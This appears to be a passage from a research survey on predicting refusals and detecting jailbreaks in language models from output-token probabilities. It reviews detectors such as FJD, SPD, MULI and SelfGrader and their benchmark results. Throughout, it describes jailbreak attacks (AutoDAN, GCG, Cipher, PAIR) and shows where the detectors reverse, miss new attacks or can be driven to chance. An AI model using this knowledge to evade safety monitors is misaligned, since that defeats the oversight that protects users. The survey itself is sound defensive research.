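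Adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the output probabilities, so two prompts can have identical output distributions but very different energies. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly determine this constant. Energy might still correlate with refusal if a model's logits tend to be higher on prompts it refuses, but someone would have to measure that for each model.

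There is also little reason to expect refused prompts to be unfamiliar. Developers train chat models on many harmful requests paired with refusals, so both a blunt request for bomb-making instructions and its refusal are familiar. The model may also answer a harmless question in a rare dialect, even though the prompt is unfamiliar. The prompts most likely to be both harmful and unfamiliar are jailbreaks, which attackers design to differ from the requests in the safety training. OOD scores are therefore better suited to detecting jailbreaks than to predicting refusals, and researchers have mostly used them for detection.

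### Free Jailbreak Detection

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, noticed that Llama 2 7B was usually less confident about its first token when the prompt was a jailbreak than when it was an ordinary request. They suggest that a jailbreak may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, or may be unfamiliar to the model. They also suggest that a model with safety training may give refusal words substantial probability even when the jailbreak works, which leaves less for the first word of the answer.

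Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) modifies the first-token confidence by putting a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." in front of the prompt and dividing the logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax. It flags the prompt as a jailbreak if the resulting confidence is below a threshold.

The instruction is meant to raise confidence on ordinary prompts more than on jailbreaks. An analysis of which parts of the input most affected the first token supports this for Vicuna 7B, where the instruction had more influence when the prompt was benign. The temperature is included because some models assign their first token such a high probability that the scores cluster just below 1.

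Changing the temperature never changes which token is on top, but it can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| | Logits | Confidence at τ = 1 | Confidence at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Sample B | 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

In sample A, one token is close behind the top token, and in sample B, two tokens are further behind. At τ = 1, the close token in sample A has a probability of 0.27, more than the combined 0.21 of the two in sample B. At τ = 2 the gaps shrink, and the two tokens in sample B have a combined probability of 0.42, compared with 0.38 for the one in sample A. A higher temperature gives more weight to how many tokens are near the top one and less to how close the nearest is. Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks resemble sample B, with many tokens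 moderately close to the top one. They found a real pair on Llama 2 7B in which the jailbreak had the higher confidence at τ = 1 (0.9999807 against 0.9999777) and the lower one at τ = 1.25.

The tests used six open models and several attacks. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks by recombining and mutating older ones. GCG appends a string of apparent gibberish found by a gradient-guided search, and MAC is a variant of it. Cipher disguises the request in code, AdvPrompter has a second language model write the jailbreak, and people wrote the hand-crafted prompts, which fall into two groups. The benign prompts came from conversations, reasoning exercises and language tests. The table gives the AUC for telling jailbreaks from benign prompts, with low confidence as the sign of a jailbreak:

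| Attack | Llama 2 7B, confidence alone | Llama 2 7B, FJD | Vicuna 13B, confidence alone | Vicuna 13B, FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| GCG | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.783 |
| MAC | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.317 | 0.809 |
| Cipher | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.303 | 0.888 |
| Hand-crafted, set against the model's safety training | 0.924 | 0.964 | 0.551 | 0.949 |
| Hand-crafted, outside what safety training covers | 0.923 | 0.955 | 0.660 | 0.951 |
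| AdvPrompter | not reported | not reported | 0.902 | 0.722 |

"Confidence alone" leaves out the added instruction but already includes a tuned temperature. Without tuning, the AutoDAN figure for Llama 2 7B is 0.874.

On Llama 2 7B, confidence alone is a good detector of every attack in the table, and FJD improves it a little. A batch of benign prompts took 394 seconds with no defence, 396 with FJD and 1,568 with SmoothLLM, a defence that runs several altered copies of each prompt. FJD also worked on GPT-3.5, using the token probabilities from OpenAI's API, with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96 on jailbreaks developed against other models.

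We can learn little about refusal from these results. The jailbreaks in the tests seem to be mostly ones that worked: Chen and colleagues used a keyword check to select successful Cipher prompts, and they left out AdvPrompter for Llama 2 because it rarely succeeded against that model. If so, the model answered most of the prompts in both groups, and the tests contained few refusals. The tests also left out plain harmful requests, which models refuse most often. A model that begins its stock refusals with near-certainty would have high confidence on such requests, so FJD would class them with the benign prompts. That error is harmless in a jailbreak detector, because the model refuses anyway, but it would be serious in a predictor of refusal.

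### The reversal on Vicuna 13B

An AUC of 0.047 means that in about 95% of comparisons, Vicuna 13B was more confident on the AutoDAN prompt than on the benign one, so the score does separate them. Flagging high confidence instead of low would give an AUC of 0.953, slightly better than FJD's 0.937. But the same change would turn the 0.902 on AdvPrompter into 0.098. An operator would need to know both the model and the attack to decide whether to flag high or low confidence.

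Chen and colleagues observe that AutoDAN prompts can produce higher confidence than benign ones. One of the prompts they print instructs the model to start its responses with "Sure, here is how to", which may explain the higher confidence. A model that follows this instruction puts nearly all its probability on "Sure" as the first word, so its confidence is close to 1. A model with thorough safety training, such as Llama 2, also tends to begin with a refusal, so the probability is split. On this reading, which the paper does not test, low confidence indicates a conflict between answering and refusing. It appears only in models that have learned to refuse, and only when the jailbreak hasn't fully suppressed the refusal.

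The reversal also occurs on other models. On Vicuna 7B, the AUC of confidence alone was 0.171 for AutoDAN and 0.030 for GCG. On Guanaco 13B, it was 0.142 for MAC. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the prompt's own text is, can reverse too. It is excellent at detecting GCG's gibberish, but Cipher prompts follow such a regular format that their text is more probable than that of benign prompts. Perplexity's AUC for Cipher on Llama 2 7B was 0.007.

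FJD corrects the sign mainly by adding an instruction, rather than by tuning the temperature. For AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B, adding the instruction raised the AUC from 0.162 to 0.786, while tuning the temperature raised it only to 0.171. The correction lowers the AUC on prompts where the sign was already right, as on AdvPrompter, where it fell from 0.902 to 0.722.

The instruction also changes the prompt, and so the response. Chen and colleagues describe the effect on benign prompts as small, but in one of their two quality tests, the share of responses that a judge preferred to a reference model's rose from 9.4% to 19.6%. FJD measures the model's confidence on the altered prompt, so a developer who wanted to forecast refusals of the original prompt would first have to check that the instruction doesn't change whether the model refuses.

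### Tuning on labelled attacks

FJD requires choosing a temperature, an instruction and a threshold, and examples labelled as jailbreak or benign help with all three. Chen and colleagues chose the temperature by trying values up to 2 in steps of 0.01 on a training set. On Llama 2 7B, the result was not sensitive to the data. A tenth of the data gave τ = 1.18 and half gave 1.25, and choosing the temperature on AutoDAN, Cipher or GCG prompts alone changed the AUC on any attack by at most 0.7 percentage points.

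However, the best temperature differs greatly between models. With the instruction, it was 1.98 for Llama 2 13B but 0.35 for Vicuna 13B, a value that sharpens the distribution instead of flattening it. The explanation that jailbreaks have many moderate rivals applies to temperatures above 1, so it can't account for the Vicuna result. For confidence alone on Vicuna 13B, the search selected 1.99, near the top of its range, and the AUC on AutoDAN was still only 0.047.

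AUC also doesn't determine where to set the threshold. At the thresholds Chen and colleagues used for AutoDAN, FJD caught 93% of the jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B and flagged 13% of the benign prompts. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 68% of the jailbreaks and flagged 23% of the benign prompts.

A second version of the method replaces the written instruction with numerical vectors, learned from labelled examples and placed before the prompt. Training adjusts the vectors so that the first distribution is nearly uniform on jailbreaks and puts nearly all its probability on one token for benign prompts. After training on GCG and AutoDAN prompts, the AUC for AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B rose from 0.796 to 0.997. For Cipher, which was not in the training set, it rose from 0.863 to 0.931. Part of the gain therefore carries over to new attacks, but the largest gains are on attacks the developer already has. An attacker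 with full access to the model and detector can reduce FJD to chance performance.

### Entropy and the wording of refusals

If these scores predict refusal only when the first words of a refusal are more predictable than those of an answer, their success should depend on how developers wrote the refusals in the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the responses to the harmful requests. In one version, each response began with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and then explained why. In another, they kept only the explanation, so a response might begin "It is highly illegal and dangerous."

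They then measured the average entropy of the first output distribution, in nats, on 250 prompts of each of three kinds:

| Model | Responses in safety training | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | stock refusal and explanation | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | explanation only | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | stock refusal and explanation | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
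| Mistral 7B | explanation only | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | stock refusal and explanation | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | explanation only | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | stock refusal and explanation | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | explanation only | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

A model would have an entropy of 0.04 if it gave one token a probability of 0.993 and another token the rest. An entropy of 1.11 is about that of three equally likely tokens.

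In all four models, harmful prompts had much lower entropy than ordinary ones after training on stock refusals, and higher entropy after training on explanations alone. Yet the models behaved almost identically on the harmful prompts, complying with at most 4% of them under either kind of training. Low entropy would have been a sign of refusal in one version of each model and a sign of an answer in the other. (This takes refusal to mean not delivering what the user asked for. Under a definition that requires the model to state that it won't help, many of the explanations would not count.)

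Kim and Kim studied why models refuse harmless requests, not how to predict refusal, and they report averages instead of an AUC. Their averages can still be used to check roughly whether entropy depends on the model's response or on the harmfulness of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on stock refusals, fully answered only 39% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. If its refusals had the same entropy as its responses to harmful prompts (0.04), and its answers had the same entropy as its responses to ordinary prompts (0.62), the average would be 0.61 × 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.62 = 0.27. The measured value is 0.25. The same calculation comes within 0.06 of the measured value in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Qwen2.5 7B trained on explanations, where the calculation gives 0.69 and the measured value is 0.57.

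This is consistent with entropy tracking the response, as a predictor of refusal requires. It doesn't prove it, because the kinds of prompt also differ in other ways, such as length and phrasing, and averages can agree by coincidence. Comparing the entropies of refused and answered prompts within the harmless set would settle the question.

To find which words affect the entropy, Kim and Kim blanked out one word of the prompt at a time and measured how much the entropy changed. They inspected the influential words in 79 of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B trained on stock refusals, they judged these words risky (such as "kill") in 61% of the prompts and meaningful to the request in 9%. In the version trained on explanations, the figures were 0% and 99%. When low entropy does accompany a refusal, a single alarming word may therefore be causing both.

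Developers are moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safe completions, so the pattern in the "explanation only" rows may become more common. An entropy threshold set for an older model could then fail on its successor, or the entropy score could rank refusals below answers, even if the two models refuse the same prompts.

### Uncertainty over the first ten tokens

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, test whether uncertainty can reveal jailbreaks that the model answers. Their detector, SENTRY, lets the model write ten tokens and computes

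Σ w(i) · (−ln p(i)), summed over the ten tokens,

where p(i) is the probability the model gave the token it wrote and w(i) is the token's weight. To find the weights, SENTRY removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes, according to a standard set of word vectors. The weights add up to 1.

Each term in the sum uses the probability of one token rather than the whole distribution, so it is not entropy as defined earlier, despite the paper's title. SENTRY decodes greedily, so that token is always the most probable one, and the score is a weighted average of −ln(confidence). SENTRY therefore measures over ten tokens roughly what FJD measures at the first. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a typical confidence of 0.99, and a score of 0.42 to one of 0.66.

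Rubenbauer and colleagues used 50 benign prompts, 50 plain harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks made by adding personas, stray colour words and similar devices to harmful requests. A keyword search decided whether the model had answered. The scores below are averages over the middle half of each group:

| Model | Benign | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Plain harmful prompts answered | Jailbreaks answered |
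|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |

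On the Llama models, jailbreaks are easy to distinguish from benign prompts. On Vicuna 13B they score slightly below benign prompts, which agrees with the reversal in FJD's tests, although those used different attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues regard the signal as a by-product of safety training and do not expect it in models with little of it. The distilled DeepSeek model doesn't fit this explanation well, because it answered nearly all the plain harmful prompts, yet its uncertainty still rose sharply on jailbreaks. The keyword search may partly explain the contrast between models, because it works poorly on those without a standard refusal phrase, including Vicuna and Mistral.

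Unlike FJD, SENTRY needs no labelled attacks to set its threshold. It uses the 75th percentile of scores on benign prompts, so it flags about a quarter of harmless requests. It caught between 94% and 100% of the answered jailbreaks on the four Llama models, but only 33% on Vicuna 13B. Compared with an unweighted average, SENTRY's weights raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.84 on Llama 3 8B but made no difference on Llama 2 7B.

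SENTRY recognises refusals by searching the ten tokens for stock phrases, not by measuring uncertainty. But the table contains some evidence on how uncertainty relates to refusal, because five of the models refused all or nearly all of the plain harmful prompts. On Llama 2 7B, the middle half of these refusals scored between 0.00 and 0.02, while the middle half of the benign prompts scored between 0.09 and 0.20. The separation was just as clear on Falcon3 7B, at 0.01 to 0.03 for refusals and 0.12 to 0.29 for benign prompts. For those two models, very low uncertainty would have been a good sign of a coming refusal. On Llama 3.2 3B, the ranges largely overlap, and the refusals scored slightly higher, at 0.11 to 0.26 against 0.07 to 0.22 for the benign prompts.

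## Classifiers trained on the whole first distribution

A classifier trained on labelled examples can use every token's probability. A word list uses only a few tokens, and confidence, entropy and energy ignore which tokens are probable. The classifier can learn refusal openings that are missing from the list, and it can treat openings such as "Here" as evidence against a refusal.

Some of that evidence is in tokens the model will almost certainly not write. Suppose "Here" has a probability of about 0.99 as the first token of a model's answer to each of two prompts, while "Sorry" has a probability of 0.001 on one prompt and 0.0000001 on the other. Confidence and refusal mass are nearly the same for both prompts, but the logarithms of the "Sorry" probabilities are −6.9 and −16.1. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compared log-probabilities with plain probabilities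 as inputs to a classifier that detects toxic prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 81% of toxic prompts using log-probabilities and 1% using plain probabilities.

*The First to Know* (2024) trained linear classifiers on the output logits of models that take images as well as text. It hypothesized that the first token's distribution holds the most information about the input, because the model grows more certain of its answer with each token it writes.

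### Predicting the type of response

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, wanted to save computation by stopping a model before it writes a stock response. They collected about 3,000 chats in four classes: requests the model should refuse, messages of thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. For each chat, they recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the response. To classify a new chat, their nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to train, finds the three recorded chats with the most similar log-probabilities and takes a majority vote of their classes.

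The classifier was tested by cross-validation, using four fifths of the chats to classify the remaining fifth and repeating this for each fifth. The F1 score for refusals was 0.997 or 0.998 on three small open models and 0.999 on two reasoning models. It was 0.995 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.987 on GPT-4o, although the interfaces to those two models returned only the 20 most probable tokens.

For the reasoning models, Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty thinking block so that the next token would be the first of the response. The classifier therefore predicts how the model responds without thinking, and thinking could change whether it refuses.

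### Prompt topic or refusal?

These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the labels come from the source of each prompt, not from the models' responses. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled every request from AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful instructions, as a refusal, and everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset as ordinary conversation. A classifier could get a perfect score by detecting harmful topics, even if it couldn't predict refusal.

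If a model refused nearly every AdvBench request, harm and refusal coincide in the data, and the F1 score can't show whether the classifier detects harm or refusal. If the model answered some of the requests, the high score is evidence against the claim that the classifier predicts refusal. For example, if the model answered 10% of them, a perfect predictor of refusal would miss a tenth of the requests labeled as refusals and have an F1 of at most 0.947.

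The cross-validation may also have been too easy. Each harmful request appears in the dataset twice, once alone and once after a harmless exchange, and *Do Stop Me Now* doesn't describe any step that keeps both versions in the same fold. With a random split, the other version of a test request would be among the training examples about four times in five, and a nearest-neighbour classifier could then label the request correctly by matching it to that version.

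*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple classifier can separate datasets of this kind by counting words and short phrases in the prompt. The paper paired harmful datasets, including AdvBench, with harmless ones, including Alpaca. The classifier was right 84% to 100% of the time, and more than 95% of the time for most pairs. Probes trained on the models' internal activations were right more than 98% of the time.

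GPT-4o then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became a question about bread. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B trained on AdvBench and Alpaca recognised only 21% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased them to remove AdvBench's usual phrasing, the probe recognised 96%. It had mostly learned the typical wording of AdvBench requests. These experiments used activations, but a classifier trained on output probabilities from the same datasets could learn the same shortcut.

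*Do Stop Me Now* contains some evidence that the first distribution reflects more than topic. The Alpaca instructions often refer to a text that Kainan and Zychlinski left out, as in "Translate the sentence below into Japanese." They found that the ordinary chats closest to the refusals were mostly these incomplete requests. The requests are harmless, so the model was probably about to write that it couldn't help. The distribution therefore seems to reflect inability as well as safety refusals. That would make it more useful for predicting refusals in the broad sense, but the labels count these chats as ordinary conversation, so classifying them as refusals would lower a classifier's score.

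In another test, they asked three small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt that forbade giving one. The prohibition moved the first distribution closer to the refusals in all three models. This is the most relevant test in the paper, because the request stays the same and only the expected response changes. But the paper shows the result for only one request, on a two-dimensional plot that can distort distances, and reports only that similar experiments gave similar results.

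### Detecting toxic prompts with few false alarms

Hu and colleagues designed MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection) to detect toxic prompts, whether or not the model refuses them. The idea is that even when a model answers a toxic prompt, it gives refusals a higher probability than it would for a harmless one.

They began by testing how well refusal itself identifies toxic prompts. They drew 100 Llama 2 responses to each of 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts, and counted how many responses to each prompt opened with a refusal phrase. This count is a fairly direct measure of the refusal rate, but the best threshold on it classified only 80.5% of the prompts correctly. The count was useless where false alarms had to be rare, apparently because Llama 2 refused some benign prompts all 100 times.

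MULI's input is the log-odds of every token in the first distribution, rescaled so that each token's values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training prompts. If x(t) is the rescaled value, the output is

score = b + Σ w(t) · x(t), summed over the whole vocabulary,

where a higher score indicates a toxic prompt. Logistic regression chooses the constant b and the weights w(t) from prompts labelled toxic or benign. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushes most of them to nearly zero, which limits overfitting when there are tens of thousands of tokens and only about 5,000 training prompts.

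Most prompts that a public chatbot receives are harmless, so Hu and colleagues emphasise how many toxic prompts a detector catches when it may flag very few benign ones. They used two collections of real conversations, ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and compared MULI on Llama 2 7B with two dedicated moderation tools and with the logit of the single token "Cannot":

| Toxic prompts caught | ToxicChat, 1% false positives | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS, 1% false positives | LMSYS, 0.1% |
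|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81% | 43% | 89% | 67% |
| Logit of "Cannot" | 34% | 8% | 44% | 2% |
| Llama Guard | 50% | 5% | 68% | 7% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 39% | 6% | 82% | 64% |

The ToxicChat test has 4,721 benign prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows only four false alarms, and a few unusual prompts can change the figures in that column considerably. MULI also had the advantage of being trained on prompts from the same collection as the test. When Hu and colleagues trained it on LMSYS and tested it on ToxicChat, it caught 33% at the 0.1% rate, still far more than the moderation tools. When they trained it on ToxicChat and tested it on LMSYS, it caught 31%, less than half as much as the OpenAI tool.

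In an appendix, Hu and colleagues test a version of MULI built on GPT-2, an early model. On ToxicChat it caught 41% of toxic prompts at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the OpenAI tool. Since GPT-2 was never trained to refuse, its next-token probabilities must reflect the prompt's topic or wording. The version built on Llama 2 7B caught twice as many toxic prompts, and detectors generally worked better when built on models that were more resistant to jailbreaks. Refusal training therefore probably adds to the signal, although GPT-2 is also much smaller and weaker than Llama 2.

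The learned weights also suggest a mixture. In the version trained on ToxicChat, "Unable" and "Cannot" are among the 1% of tokens that count most strongly towards toxicity, but the weight of "Sorry" is close to zero. In the version trained on LMSYS, "Sorry" is in the top 3%. (These ranks follow the paper's formula; its prose reverses them.) The weight of "Sorry" in the ToxicChat version may be near zero because the penalty favours keeping one of several tokens that carry the same information, so a near-zero weight doesn't mean that "Sorry" is uninformative.

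MULI's worst false alarms on ToxicChat were sexual but permitted requests, such as "Tell me something risque". A cautious model might well refuse these. If Llama 2 did, these false alarms about toxicity would have been correct predictions of refusal.

### Detecting jailbreaks from the shape of five distributions

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak detector called Single Pass Detection (SPD). Its input is 250 numbers, the values of −ln p for the 50 most probable tokens at each of the first five positions of the response. The input does not include which tokens these values belong to, so SPD is closer to a detailed version of confidence and entropy than to a word list.

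These classifiers take the whole first distribution as input because its entropy tends to differ between benign and jailbreak prompts. Candogan and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts of each kind and found that the distribution usually had one or two probable tokens for benign prompts and more for jailbreaks. Free Jailbreak Detection, which uses first-token confidence, relies on the same difference.

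SPD classifies each prompt by passing the 250 numbers to a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of training examples. The version used here allows a curved boundary, so it can learn to flag both very flat and very peaked distributions, which a single entropy threshold cannot do. This may be why SPD caught 96% of AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna 13B, where ranking by first-token confidence alone had placed nearly all such prompts the wrong way round.

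Overall, SPD caught 99.8% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B and flagged at most 0.25% of the prompts in each of two benign datasets. On Vicuna 13B it caught 93.7% and flagged about 12% of benign prompts, so most of the prompts it flagged would be benign wherever attacks are rare. SPD takes 0.23 seconds per prompt on Llama 2, compared with about 20 seconds for SmoothLLM. Candogan and colleagues count it as one forward pass, though the model must generate four tokens before SPD can read all five positions.

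For closed models, they used the five most probable tokens, which were all that OpenAI's interface returned, and read 25 positions instead of five:

| Model, with top-5 access | Jailbreaks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 13% |

The restriction barely hurt detection on Llama 2, but it lowered the share of jailbreaks caught on Vicuna by 15 percentage points. The GPT-4 result is rough because Candogan and colleagues had only 15 jailbreaks for training and 40 for testing.

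This test probably included few refusals to predict, as did the tests of Free Jailbreak Detection. Candogan and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had worked, and the models presumably answered nearly all the benign prompts. Predicting "no refusal" for every prompt would have been right almost every time but would have detected no jailbreaks.

One of their experiments suggests that SPD, like Free Jailbreak Detection, could misclassify a stock refusal as a benign answer. When they told Vicuna to start its responses to benign prompts with "Sure, here is", an opening as fixed as a stock refusal's, the share that SPD flagged fell from 11.8% to 0.5%.

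### Asking the model for a rating

Instead of reading the start of the model's normal response, a developer can ask a question whose answer is a single token. SelfGrader, the method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, puts the user's prompt inside an instruction to rate how malicious it is, for example from 0 to 9. The instruction includes sample questions with their ratings. SelfGrader takes the logits of the number tokens only, turns them into probabilities and computes the average rating. A separate instruction asks how benign the prompt is. On a scale from 0 to 9, the final score is

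½ · m + ½ · (9 − g),

where m is the average malicious rating and g is the average benign rating. If m is 7 and g is 1, the score is 7.5. SelfGrader blocks the prompt because this is above the midpoint of 4.5.

On Llama 3 8B, with a scale from 0 to 100, SelfGrader let through 2.5% of jailbreak prompts, averaged over six kinds of attack, and blocked 1.9% of benign prompts, averaged over four datasets. Without the benign rating, it blocked 29% of benign prompts, and without the malicious rating, it let through 48% of jailbreaks. Removing the sample questions raised the share of jailbreaks let through to 70%. On Vicuna 13B, where Zhang and colleagues had to use a scale from 0 to 9, SelfGrader let through 18.5% of jailbreaks on average and 55% of those written by hand.

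SelfGrader applies the standard in its instructions, which may differ from the one the model follows when it answers. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the rules and examples so that medical questions counted as forbidden. SelfGrader then blocked 94% of the questions from a medical exam dataset, up from 0.4%, though the model was unchanged. Such a score is useful for enforcing a policy, but it can predict refusal only as far as the policy matches the model's behaviour.

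### What a fair test needs

To show that a classifier predicts refusal, researchers must generate the full responses and label them. None of the four methods' main tests did this. Habibi and colleagues did it for the simpler score based on the probability of "I can't", and got an AUC of 0.764 on Llama 3.2 3B. *Do Stop Me Now* reports a refusal F1 of 0.998 on the same model. The two studies used different scores and prompts, so the labels can't account for the whole difference, but the comparison is a reason to treat the higher figure with caution.

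The prompts should also come from all four pools that Joad and colleagues used, including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Researchers could then compute the AUC separately for harmful and harmless prompts, so that a classifier could not score well just by recognising harm.

Classifying borderline prompts is much harder than the usual test of separating AdvBench from everyday requests. On Llama 3 8B, SelfGrader blocked 1.4% of ordinary instructions but 6.3% of the prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measured entropy inside the model rather than at its output, and found that AdvBench requests were easy to separate from routine chat but overlapped substantially with the benign prompts in the JailbreakBench benchmark. One prompt labeled benign there is a request for an email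 that gets a user to give their login credentials, so even the harm labels are debatable near the boundary.

Classifiers can also do worse on harmful prompts worded differently from those they were trained on. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a probe trained on AdvBench gave harmful AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97, but gave the unsafe prompts in XSTest an average of 0.49.

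*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) offers a good design for controlling wording. It uses XSTest, whose harmless and harmful questions share alarming words. Tsatsos grouped each type of harmless question with its harmful counterpart, trained probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth. He also trained a classifier on the text alone to measure how well the wording predicts the label. His labels concern harm, but the same design would work with labels for refusal.

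Candogan and colleagues made a similar comparison in an appendix to the SPD paper. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to detect jailbreaks from the text of the prompt. It detected 97% of the gibberish prompts from GCG but none of the AutoDAN prompts, on which SPD did well. This is some evidence that the output distributions contain information that is hard to get from the text, though RoBERTa's input length is limited and part of the AutoDAN prompts had to be cut off.

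The same appendix reports tests of SPD on attacks missing from its training data. The table shows the share of attacks SPD caught on Vicuna 13B. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model rewrites a request until it works.

| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 98.5% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 5.3% | 0.0% | 82.7% |

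SPD did better on new attacks that resembled old ones. After training on PAIR, it caught 84% of prompts from PAP, an attack that also uses a language model to write persuasive requests. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the training data needs an example of each type of attack, which they consider a minor drawback because retraining takes seconds. That is true once someone has noticed a new type of attack, but until then SPD may miss every instance of it.

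Unfamiliar benign prompts can be just as difficult. On Vicuna, SPD flagged 67.6% of the prompts in a collection of programming tasks, and adding 200 such tasks to the training data cut this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, it flagged only 0.2% without any additional training. But when *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) trained and tested SPD on a different pool of prompts for Llama 2 7B, the classifier's F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.99 in the original paper.

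Results for one model may not carry over to another. *Do Stop Me Now*, MULI and SPD all fit a separate classifier to each model, and Kainan and Zychlinski note that token probabilities are not comparable between models. Compressing a model can also affect the results. When Hu and colleagues built MULI on a version of Llama 2 7B that stores its weights at lower precision, it caught 18% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 44% for the uncompressed model. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test on the exact version of the model in use.

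## Following the distribution over the first several tokens

The first output distribution depends only on the prompt. Later distributions also depend on the tokens the model has already written, so a forecast can take into account whether "I'm" was followed by "sorry" or "happy". Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how early in the response a refusal becomes settled.

### When the wording becomes a refusal

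Howard and colleagues traced the refusals of Qwen2.5 7B token by token. On the harmful prompts of the JailbreakBench benchmark, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". In the traces they print, the tokens fall as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | I | 'm | sorry | , | but | I | cannot, can or don |

"Can" and "don" are the first parts of "can't" and "don't". After position 1, the response could still become "I'm happy to help". "Sorry" at position 3 makes a refusal very likely, although "I'm sorry to hear that" can also open a sympathetic answer. The explicit refusal doesn't appear until position 7.

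Their method, refusal-gated decoding, uses this regularity to forecast whether the model will refuse. The model decodes greedily, and after each token the software compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. After "I", for example, it keeps checking, because the text could still become "I cannot". It forecasts a refusal if the text completes an opening, and an answer once the text can no longer match any opening on the list. The list combines standard phrases with openings learned from each model's refusals of other prompts.

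Three judge models read responses of up to 128 tokens and decided by majority vote which ones were refusals. The forecast missed 2.5% of refusals by Llama 3.1 8B and 20.3% of those by Qwen2.5 7B, with the other five models in between. It mistook at most 1.9% of non-refusals for refusals on any model and dataset. Ruling out a refusal took between 1.4 and 3.1 tokens on average, depending on the model. These results are better evidence about refusal than those of most jailbreak detectors, because the labels are based on what the model did and the prompts include harmless ones.

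The forecast missed so many of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals because the model's uniform wording is limited to plainly harmful requests. Of the 225 refusals the forecast missed, 134 opened by deflecting, for example with "I'm here to provide factual information", and 72 opened by objecting to the request without yet declining it. Only 10 refused explicitly in words that weren't on the list.

The forecast uses only the most probable token at each position. Howard and colleagues also tried a version for Llama 3.1 8B that uses the tokens' probabilities. When the top token fits no refusal opening, this version adds up the probabilities of the likely tokens that do fit one. If the sum reaches a threshold, such as 5%, it appends the most probable of these tokens and continues. With that threshold and a temperature of 2.0, the share of JailbreakBench prompts handled as the benchmark expects fell from 89.4%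 to 84.0%. This is probably because a model often answers a prompt even when refusal words have a probability of 5%, and appending such a word turns the answer into a refusal.

### Safety training that acts on the opening

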